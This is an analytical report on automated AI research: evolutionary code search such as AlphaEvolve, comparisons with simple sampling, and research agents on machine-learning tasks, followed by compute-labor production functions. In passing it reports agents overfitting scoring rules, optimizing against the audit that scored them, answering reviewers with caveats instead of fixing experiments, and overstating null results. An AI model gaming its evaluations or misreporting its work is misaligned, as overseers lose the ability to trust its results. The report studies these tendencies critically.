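AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Strassen's method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49. Novikov and colleagues gave the system a standard program that looks for multiplication schemes by gradient descent, using Adam. The system evolved a better version of that program, which found the scheme, so the language model didn't write it down directly.

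The improved program used AdamW instead of Adam, started from smaller random values, added noise to the search, and penalised values far from integers or half-integers. Most of these are familiar techniques, but together they produced a result that people had sought for 56 years. The changes took 15 mutations. If a run made 3,000 proposals and only these 15 were useful, the success rate was about 1 in 200. At the same odds for each change, finding all 15 in one proposal would take about 3 × 10^34 attempts.

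Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, reports several improvements to Google's own computing:

- AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- It sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for Transformers, by up to 32.5%.
- It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.
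- It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in the design of a forthcoming TPU, its own AI chip.

These are Google's own figures. The savings are useful at Google's size but small compared with the growth of compute. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, compute increases by 1% in less than three days. The first two figures also imply that the kernel took only about 5% of Gemini's training time, which limits what an even faster version could save.

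A computer can also score all four improvements without training a large model. They are therefore good evidence that this kind of search works when trials are reliable and take fairly little compute, but they don't show that it can find learning methods whose value appears only in a large training run.

### How much the evolution adds

AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve have many components, and their successes alone don't show which ones matter. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler procedures. In independent sampling, a language model answers the same prompt repeatedly, and the researcher keeps the best program. In sequential sampling, the model writes 20 programs in each of ten rounds. From the second round on, its prompt includes three earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

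Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows results for five of the nine.

| Problem | Better is | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
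| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

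All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling won two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so it would be fair to call sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve about equal.

The simple methods also took less time, one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because more of their programs can run in parallel. With 50 programs for each method, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems in designing heuristics for hard optimization tasks. In ten Kaggle competitions, though, independent sampling matched or beat the agent AIDE on only two, while sequential sampling did so on six. Seeing earlier programs evidently helps on some tasks, even when the best ones aren't selected.

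AlphaEvolve's evolutionary method may still be necessary. On the spheres problem, all three $20 searches ended far below the 592 that people had already reached, while AlphaEvolve reached 593 from a simple starting point. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so it is unclear from these results how much its evolutionary method contributed. Gideoni and colleagues think their conclusion would hold at larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study in which a very simple system, at hundreds of dollars per experiment, was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

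However, there is some evidence that the design of an evolutionary search can make a difference. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source evolutionary system that outperformed both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems under matched conditions. But this compared it only with other evolutionary systems. A comparison with independent sampling on the same budget would be more informative.

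### What the person setting the problem adds

Gideoni and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the problem they gave to the search. The uncertainty inequality limits how closely a function and its frequency spectrum can both be confined, and the task is to find a function that comes as close to that limit as possible. Earlier mathematicians had built candidates from four standard polynomials, which left a few numbers to adjust. Their candidates reached 0.3523, and every automated search using the same construction reached 0.3521.

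The researchers then rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight instead of four. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482. The change to the search space improved the result roughly twenty times as much as the automated search had. Conversely, when the researchers limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

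Hints in the prompt can also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known total and includes advice to place larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and to use particular optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve found the known packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that only described the task. Six runs are weak evidence, because if the hints had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would still be a one in five chance that all three runs with hints would succeed.

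The same expert prompt lowered the scores of the simpler methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt's hints after seeing what ShinkaEvolve got wrong, which would explain why the hints didn't suit methods that made different mistakes. If so, part of the insight behind the $12 result came from earlier runs whose cost isn't included in that figure.

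The amount of work people must do to set up a search varies widely. Google DeepMind says that it set up most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments in a matter of hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. The difference probably comes from how easily each problem can be scored. For packing circles, the score follows directly from the question. In less tidy problems, a first attempt at a scoring rule often rewards something the expert didn't want, and the expert learns this only by seeing the results.

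*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues, tests AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Gideoni and colleagues, it notes that a good formulation of the problem, or telling the system about a relevant theorem, could determine whether the search beat the record or got stuck.

### Starting from known algorithms

If these searches are efficient because of the model's knowledge, giving the model more knowledge should help. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* on the design of general-purpose optimizers, which look for a function's best input using only the function's values.

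Researchers first estimated which parts of a prompt influence the code a model writes, by tracing each piece of output back through the network to the input. Across six open models, the example code and the short instruction saying what to do with it had the strongest influence relative to their length. The example's score had very little influence, although in a system like this the score determines which program becomes the next parent. Selection therefore happens mainly outside the language model, when the surrounding program chooses which code to show it.

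Huang and colleagues then built a simple search. It keeps only the best program so far and prompts the language model either to refine it or to write something new. It starts from one of five established algorithms, and every tenth prompt is to refine another of the five. The researchers compared it with six other systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on 47 test problems, with three language models and 100 proposals per run. The simple search had the best average rank in five of six combinations of problem set and language model.

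The other systems started from a basic random-search program, so this tested the value of good starting material more than the search strategies. The closest comparison is with LLaMEA, whose search rule Huang and colleagues adopted. Scores on the continuous problems were scaled so that the best system on each problem gets 1. Adding the known algorithms raised the average score from 0.73 to 0.89 with an OpenAI model and from 0.78 to 0.96 with Alibaba's. It made almost no difference with Google's, at 0.87 compared with 0.88.

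For one of the two problem sets, the five starting algorithms were those that had already done best on each problem. For the other, they were the same five popular methods for every problem. The advantage there was at least as large, so the gain didn't depend on knowing in advance which algorithms would do best. It still depended on decades of research into such optimizers, and someone searching for an unfamiliar kind of learning algorithm would have no similar list of methods to start from.

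### A test of stating hypotheses

Scientists usually form a hypothesis, predict what will happen, run the experiment and think about why the prediction failed, rather than trying things at random and keeping what works. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, made a language model follow these steps, expecting this to need fewer trials than evolution.

The task was to work out the short DNA pattern that a protein attaches to from about 200 stretches of DNA that it binds. A program's score is the chance that its pattern ranks a real binding site above a decoy, so guessing gives 0.5. After about two months, the system had produced an algorithm that averaged 0.842 across 132 proteins and ran 11 times faster than STREME, a standard tool that averaged 0.803.

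Smith reports 2,151 calls to the language model and contrasts them with the 2,000,000 programs that FunSearch used on one mathematical problem. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of hypotheses because the problems and the language models are different. The calls also differ in size. Each of Smith's was a whole working session, averaging 106,000 tokens, for a total of 229 million. A 20-line function takes perhaps 200 tokens to write, so two million of them would take about 400 million, plus the prompts. FunSearch may therefore have used only several times as much text as Smith, despite making about a thousand times as many calls.

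Smith's own ablations, in which he removed parts of the method to see what they contributed, are much better evidence. He wrote down the analysis in advance and ran ten versions of the system ten times each. For comparison, he collected about 200 independent attempts, giving the model the same kind of prompt but only one try each time. All versions used the same language model and the same 15 test problems.

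After 15 evaluated programs, the full scientific method averaged 0.794. The expected best score from 15 independent attempts with the same prompt was 0.846, using about a seventh as many tokens. Removing all the scientific steps from the loop also raised its average to 0.846. The best version, which scored 0.890, was given only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and its last attempt. Seven of the ten versions did not beat independent attempts.

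The model was also poor at predicting its results. When asked for the range its next score would fall in, it was right between 32% and 61% of the time, depending on the version, and most of its wrong predictions were too optimistic. Its predictions didn't improve during a run.

Even the 0.890 is less impressive than it looks. Smith scored programs from all the versions on 53 held-out data sets with real DNA as decoys. The best program from the full method got 0.877, the best independent attempt 0.876 and the best from the minimal loop 0.874. Because these programs were picked for their held-out scores, someone who had only the 15 test problems would not have known to choose them. In one run, the held-out score fell from 0.844 to 0.699 while the score guiding the search kept rising.

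Smith concludes that such systems succeed by sampling and recombining what the model learned in training. That may be right, but a single researcher ran the experiment, on one task with one language model, GLM-4.7. A stronger model might make better use of its hypotheses. With ten runs per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.06 between versions, so it provides little evidence about the individual steps. Smith found that removing steps helped, but he had predicted the opposite and labels the finding exploratory.

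The project's history gives some support to the view that people's choices matter more. The first 1,588 calls ended with 49 sessions without progress. Smith then found that his artificial test data predicted real performance poorly and that his software was deleting detailed feedback before the model could read it. He replaced the data, restored the feedback and made other changes, and the system reached its best result in 500 more calls. Smith attributes the improvement to the repairs rather than the search algorithm.

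### Brute force or borrowed insight

These systems can be seen as successful brute force. A computer generates programs, tests them automatically and keeps the best, and nobody has to understand why the best one works. Independent sampling is about as crude as a search can be, yet for $20 it came close to matching far more elaborate systems. The results can also be new, as with the 48 multiplications. Supporters of this view can add that the language model's knowledge also came from compute, much as Sutton's essay predicts, because a general training procedure extracted it from text without anyone explaining algorithms to the model.

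On the other reading, the brute-force part of the search works only because people have already supplied most of the insight. AutoML-Zero's random search could not find backpropagation, but a language model can write it on request because people discovered it and published it many times. People also chose the problem, put it in a form a computer can score and decided what the programs could express. In its customer documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud asks customers to provide working code and the measures by which to judge it.

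The model's knowledge clearly counts as insight under this report's definition. The definition doesn't settle who deserves the credit, but that hardly matters for forecasting. Forecasts depend much more on whether compute can keep producing such knowledge once a search has used what people have already published.

The second reading better explains the experiments so far. Changing the search procedure had small and inconsistent effects, while changing the search space, the starting programs or the evaluator often had large ones. But supporters of this reading sometimes set too strict a standard for discovery. Refusing to count recombinations of known techniques would also exclude much human research in machine learning, since people build on the literature too, as they did with Adam and SwiGLU.

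The first reading could still turn out to be right about the future, because new search results enter the literature and the next language model can learn from them. If each round of search raises the density of good candidates for the next, compute could replace a growing share of new human insight. But if searches mostly find particular constructions and slightly faster kernels, which teach a model little about where else to look, the stock of borrowed ideas will become less useful as people and machines work through it. AlphaEvolve has mostly found constructions and kernels of this kind, though partly because of the problems people gave it.

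### Discoveries made after the training cutoff

Testing a language model on a discovery made after its training data ended is one way to separate search from memory. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data stop in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's results appeared that May. Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the models can't have done this by remembering AlphaEvolve's answers.

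A test like this rules out copying the answer, but not copying most of the steps that lead to it. The earlier record for circle packing was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve improved it by less than 0.1%. A model trained before 2025 could have learned how people reached the old record. Researchers can also leak information about the discovery into the test. They chose problems they knew could be improved, and used the formulations with which AlphaEvolve had improved them. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt even gives AlphaEvolve's total as the number to beat. An agent with web access can also look things up. In Smith's ablations, the model made between 3 and 14 outside queries per run, mostly about the known binding patterns of the test proteins and standard algorithms.

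Failure would also be hard to interpret. A model that doesn't make a discovery in 1,000 attempts may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may make the discovery only once in 10,000 attempts on average.

Measuring the density before and after a method's publication would be more informative. Suppose two similar language models have training data that end shortly before and shortly after someone publishes a new training method. Researchers give both models the same problem, worded by people who haven't heard of the method, and count how often it appears among the proposals. If the rate is 1 in 100,000 for the older model and 1 in 10 for the newer one, publication made the method 10,000 times more likely to be proposed, a gain of about 13 bits. Without the publication, a search would have needed about 100,000 proposals on average, each tested well enough to recognise the method. Forecasters could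 use this to estimate how much compute could have replaced that particular human insight.

Such a test would still have two weaknesses. First, several groups are often already close to a discovery made within months of the cutoff, so it may be unusually easy to reach from the existing literature. Second, the discoveries that matter most for the argument are old. To test whether a language model could have proposed residual connections, researchers would need one trained only on text from before their introduction in 2015. That model would have far less text about neural networks to learn from than today's models do, so if it failed, researchers couldn't tell whether the idea was out of reach or the model was just weaker.

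## What research agents running in parallel have discovered in machine learning

AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve use a language model to write programs, but a fixed procedure determines the model's input and what happens to its output. A research agent can do more of the work itself, including reading papers, choosing an experiment, writing the code, starting the training run, examining what went wrong and deciding what to try next. Several agents can work at once and read one another's results. Companies and universities tried this on real machine-learning problems throughout 2026, and the agents did far better on tasks that a computer could score than on tasks that people had to judge.

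### Autoresearch and the charge that it was old

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, gave one agent the 630-line program for training a small language model and let it run for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. Together, the changes made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster. Karpathy, who called the system autoresearch, expects the leading companies to run swarms of such agents on small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones.

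Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning and architecture search that companies had used for years. He answered that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They ran each of nine methods three times on Karpathy's task, with 24 hours of training time per run and five minutes per trial. Most methods could change only 14 settings, within ranges the researchers chose, but one agent could rewrite the training code. The score is bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text. Lower is better, and Karpathy's starting recipe scored about 0.991.

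| Method | What it could change | Best score, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any training code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | any training code | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

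TPE is a form of Bayesian optimization, and CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that learns which combinations of settings tend to do well. Ferreira and colleagues say that the best code-writing agent fell short of TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between repeat runs, so the two effectively tied. Even a tie counts against Karpathy's reply, because his kind of agent could change anything in the program and still did no better than TPE, a method from 2011 that could change only 14 settings.

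The agent restricted to those settings finished behind random search. It stayed close to its starting point, trying values that varied only about an eighth as much as random search's. Centaur did best by combining CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes settings, and on 30% of trials the language model is given the proposal and what CMA-ES has learned so far, and can replace the proposal.

These were models from March 2026, and the agent's freedom to write code can help only if there is something to find outside the 14 settings. A later result suggests that there was. Richard Socher's company Recursive builds automated research systems, and Socher (2026), in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, reports that its system lowered the best community score on the same task from 0.9372 to 0.9109 after a day or two of searching. That is equivalent to reaching the same loss 1.3 times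 as fast. (The scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because Recursive used faster chips, which do more training in five minutes.)

One of the system's changes gave the network tables with entries for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and fed these entries into its attention layers. A search over the 14 settings could not have found this change, but the idea isn't new, and Recursive itself connects it to existing techniques. The company also reports cutting a much-contested speed record for training another small model from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, though official timing is still pending. All these figures are self-reported.

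*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) argues that agents do much more than tune hyperparameters. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video, and the choice of architecture explained 94% of the differences in score. But the agents chose from a list of six pretrained networks and five ways of combining video frames. One of the six networks was far better than the rest, and 50 random picks would almost certainly include it. The 94% therefore measures how much the listed options differ and is little evidence of the agents' inventiveness. Li also has ties to the tool under test, and the paper's best score is 0.92 in one table and 0.99 in another.

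### A forty-dollar search in an environment people built

An agent may need very few trials if people prepare the problem well. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent search for a better way to allocate compute when a trained model answers a question. The simplest rule is a majority vote among 64 answers. More elaborate rules stop early when the answers agree, or abandon unpromising attempts.

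The researchers first recorded 128 attempts at every question by each of four small models, noting the answer each attempt would have given at regular points. A candidate rule determines when to start another attempt, continue one, check its current answer, drop it, or stop altogether. The researchers can score a rule by replaying the recorded attempts instead of running the model again.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote five rules in turn, reading the scores and detailed logs of the earlier ones before each new attempt. The search by this system, AutoTTS, took 160 minutes and cost $39.90. That price apparently excludes the recordings, which came to about 230 million tokens for the 30 search questions, based on the token counts Zheng and colleagues report. They chose the winning rule using the 2024 AIME and tested it on two competitions from 2025. The table averages the test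 results over both competitions and all four models.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Most common of 64 answers | 45.2% | 1,083,000 |
| ASC, a hand-written rule that stops when answers agree | 45.2% | 507,000 |
| Agent's rule, low-budget setting | 45.3% | 331,000 |
| Agent's rule, high-budget setting | 47.1% | 622,000 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise the saving of about 70% compared with the 64 answers. The saving is about 35% compared with ASC, which is still good for $40. However, most of the high-budget setting's extra accuracy comes from one of the four models. On the largest model, ASC scored 62.8% with 486,000 tokens, while the agent's rule scored 62.7% with 711,000.

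According to The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, the rule tracks how agreement among the answers changes over time instead of reacting to a single reading. If agreement is barely rising, it opens more attempts, and it gives extra compute to attempts that match the current majority. It drops an attempt only after several rounds of disagreement with the majority. Zheng and colleagues think people would have had trouble arriving at this combination by intuition.

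AutoTTS relied on a restriction set by people. In early tests, the agent wrote rules with up to ten adjustable numbers and chose extreme values that suited the questions used in the search. The researchers then required every rule to have a single adjustable number, with larger values meaning a larger budget. Without that requirement, average accuracy across all three competitions fell from 53.1% to 49.0%. The search also covered only five candidates, so AutoTTS is better evidence for well-built environments and informed guesses than for brute force.

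### Anthropic's automated researchers

A larger experiment came from Anthropic in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, flattery and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard. Each trial trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

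People chose the ten behaviours and three to five benchmarks for each. A method's score on a benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. These scores were combined so that failing any benchmark gave a total of zero. A separate evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Language-model charges were about $4 an hour for each agent and at most $960 for a full run, with processors an additional cost.

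For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience were paid $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents could revise their ideas after seeing results, but the researchers couldn't. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it has some selection bias. If the agents worked at an even pace for the full 48 hours, they had scored about 20 methods by the time they passed the best of the four or so human ideas for each behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that many quick attempts with feedback can beat a few careful attempts without it, but not whose first guesses were better.

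Selection bias probably explains only a small part of the gains, because they carried over to tests the agents hadn't optimized for. The top method for every behaviour beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark, and the chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The second group still had some human insight to draw on, because all the agents began by reading a survey of the published literature. In a set of single runs on flattery, removing that survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

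In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been optimizing for that same audit, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

Anthropic made all of these measurements itself. OpenAI has offered less detail. It advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller one and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who tested agents on open-ended questions, point out that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

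### When nobody can write the score in advance

In that experiment, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data has drifted away from the kind of data a model is built for. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 for the language model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

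The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents and the original authors started with very similar hypotheses. The agents' problems began when they tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-made datasets, got weak results and dropped those hypotheses within ten hours. The agent working on the personas question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers identified many of the flaws that people later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

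Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers may be harsh on a paper about their own question when they know a machine wrote it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, the standard was high, since the original authors had taken months. No one would be surprised if a doctoral student wrote a paper in six days and it was rejected.

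A much larger collection of agent research appeared in November. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a preprint by Ahmad and colleagues about 936 studies that agents from 35 laboratories wrote in twelve weeks. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics. Most of the experiments used small language models, so other agents could check results by running the code.

The agents were good at checking results. They often corrected their own claims before publication, and agent-run audits reproduced every headline result they tested. The agents were worse at interpreting results. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed.

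Maier reports two comparisons of novelty in human and agent research, with quite different results. In continual learning, which concerns models that learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, 90% of 166 human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. But the human papers had all passed review at major conferences, which favour novelty, and nobody had filtered the agent studies that way. The fairer comparison used 202 human preprints matched by date. Two language models rated the human papers only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the agent papers about two points higher for rigour. Language models may be poor judges of novelty, so the true gap probably lies between these two results.

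### Tuning, recombination and new principles

An agent's discovery counts as tuning if it changes values or picks options that the starting program or the search space already listed. It counts as recombination if it adds or joins mechanisms that people had already published, even if they were published for another purpose. It counts as a new principle only if its mechanism or explanation has no published precedent and it works outside the task where the agent found it.

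Several of the candidate discoveries come from *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), an October report from Sakana AI on its own system. In one case, people supplied a goal and a program that uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model in mathematics, and the agents improved the program. After 50 research cycles, the best version raised accuracy on held-out problems from 47.8% to 68.0%. Lange and colleagues trace most of its changes to recent papers. One of these changes loosened the limit on how much training can raise the probability of unlikely tokens.

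In another case, agents started from a published system that turns a document into small changes to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions without rereading the document. The system worked poorly on long documents because it made separate changes for each part and then mixed them together. The agents found that using the question to choose between the parts raised accuracy from at most 51.7% to 90.8%, and further changes raised it to 98.0%. They diagnosed the problem well, but their final version processes the text after seeing the question, so it loses the convenience of preparing a document once for any question. The task, finding one of up to four planted numbers, was also artificial.

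| Find | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch's 20 changes (Kahn) | probably mostly tuning | Adjusting 14 listed settings works as well on this task |
| Best collision detector (Li) | tuning | Every component was on the list |
| Tables of neighbouring tokens (Socher) | recombination | Related techniques already existed |
| Methods against bad behaviour (Chen and colleagues) | recombination | Mostly built on published training methods |
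| Reinforcement-learning program (Lange and colleagues) | recombination, with tuning | Most of the changes came from recent papers |
| Choosing document parts by the question (Lange and colleagues) | recombination | Search engines already select text by the query |
| Learned evolution strategy (Lange and colleagues) | recombination | Small neural networks adjust a version of CMA-ES |
| AutoTTS's rule (Zheng and colleagues) | recombination | Moving averages, early stopping and pruning were all familiar |

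None of the eight is clearly a new principle, but the last two are the best candidates. AutoTTS's rule also worked on a different family of models and on science questions, and the evolution strategy matched or beat ordinary CMA-ES on five of seven robot-control tasks that the agents hadn't used in their search.

Much human work, including SwiGLU, would count as recombination too. If one human paper in 100 contained a new principle, a sample of eight would include one only about 8% of the time. The absence of new principles in this sample is therefore weak evidence that agents can't discover them. It is better evidence about where the reported gains currently come from, because the developers had strong reasons to publicise anything more original.

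Lange and colleagues blame a limited "ideation radius" and short-sighted hill-climbing. An agent tends to propose things close to its starting program and to what it has read, then keeps whichever change raises the score next. Their system tries to counter this by making agents write down a hypothesis and a plan before running anything, but they concede that the reinforcement-learning gains still came from combining existing techniques. A short-sighted search would discard a principle that at first lowers the score, or one whose first test is too small. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after tests that were too small.

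### More agents, or more copies of the same idea

If every agent runs the same language model and reads the same papers, extra agents may mostly repeat one another. Suppose each proposal is idea i with probability p_i. After N independent proposals, the expected number of distinct ideas is

Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^N].

If agents propose one favourite idea 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each, ten proposals contain about two distinct ideas, and 100 contain about seven. If all eleven ideas were equally likely, 12 proposals would cover seven of them. In this example, repeating the favourite idea wastes most of the trials, but running more agents does eventually produce the rare ideas.

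Chen and colleagues' agents mostly used the same kind of method on each problem. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on preferences between answers. The exponential of the Shannon entropy expresses diversity as an equivalent number of equally common categories, and for a 98% majority it is about 1.1. These figures count only broad families, and methods within a family differed in their data and details.

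Diversity stayed roughly flat or fell slightly during the runs while scores kept rising. Starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't improve the results. When the researchers accepted only methods that a language model judged novel, the two winners were more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but one did worse in the wider audit. So crowding did little measurable harm on these problems, perhaps because the popular approach was already good. If the best approach is unpopular, a crowded search could miss it without anyone noticing.

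Few studies have directly measured how much extra agents help. Lange and colleagues ran their reinforcement-learning search with one, two and four workers, three times each. Two workers matched the single worker's best score in less than half the time. Four brought no further improvement, and the researchers suspect that larger groups concentrate on similar local changes. But the workers share a fixed budget of research cycles, so the experiment seems to have divided the same number of trials among more workers. Each of four workers then has fewer chances to build on its own results, which would limit the gain even if none duplicated another's work. Giving every added worker its own budget would be a better test of brute-force search.

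Communication between agents seems to speed up progress and narrow the search. Maier reports that in controlled trials in the 936-study project, agents that saw each other's scores gathered around an early leader instead of exploring. Lange and colleagues found that sharing notes sped up progress, though final scores didn't differ significantly. Removing the forum from Chen and colleagues' system lowered the score on flattery from 23.3% to 17.1%, but this compares only one run with the forum and one without. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) claims that swarms without institutions duplicate effort and tend to herd. It proposes grants, reviews and reputations for agents as a remedy, but the benefits of this design haven't been measured yet.

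### Choosing questions and judging answers

People chose the problem or topic in all the cases above. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let agents choose the question too, within an area that a person described in a sentence or two. Over 13 development runs, changes to that description coincided with large shifts in what the agents chose to study. Other parts of the system may also have changed between runs, but a short hint from a person can evidently have a large effect. All five final runs produced a complete paper, and AI reviewers rated these papers at or near the standard of a workshop, which is lower than that of a main conference.

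Judging results becomes harder than producing them when enough agents are working. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes giving groups of agents a research scope but no ideas to pursue. It reports that the agents produced candidate results faster than its authors could assess whether the results were correct, new or useful.

Agents can do some of this assessment cheaply. In the 936-study project, a journal run by agents handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or under four cents each. But reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts and raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Running the code was much more informative, although it can't establish whether a result matters.

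Each trial in open-ended research takes an expert's time as well as compute, and cheaper compute doesn't reduce that time. If an expert needs one working day to review each paper, reviewing 1,000 agent-written papers would take one person about four years.

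## How far compute and ideas replace each other in AI research

To improve its methods, a company has to combine compute with expert review and other inputs, most of which don't get cheaper when chips do. How much this slows progress depends on how easily extra compute can make up for a shortage of the other inputs. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces.

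### A formula with two inputs

The usual choice is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is the compute available for research, and L is cognitive labor, the thinking that people or AI systems put into research. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 10 means progress ten times as fast. The weight α is the importance of compute at the starting point, where 1% more compute speeds up progress by α%. The parameter ρ controls how well one input replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is

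σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

If ρ is above 0, so that σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for having none of the other. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, so progress stops when either runs out, and adding more of just one can speed it up only so far. If ρ is exactly 0, progress still needs both inputs, but adding more of either can speed it up without limit.

For complements with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, K^−0.2 shrinks towards zero as K grows, which leaves a ceiling of (1/2)^(−5), or 32. The table shows how fast progress becomes when one input grows and the other stays fixed.

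| ρ | σ | 10 times the input | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no limit |

Tom Davidson (2025) uses these ceilings in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He asks what would happen if AI systems supplied unlimited research labor while the stock of chips stayed the same.

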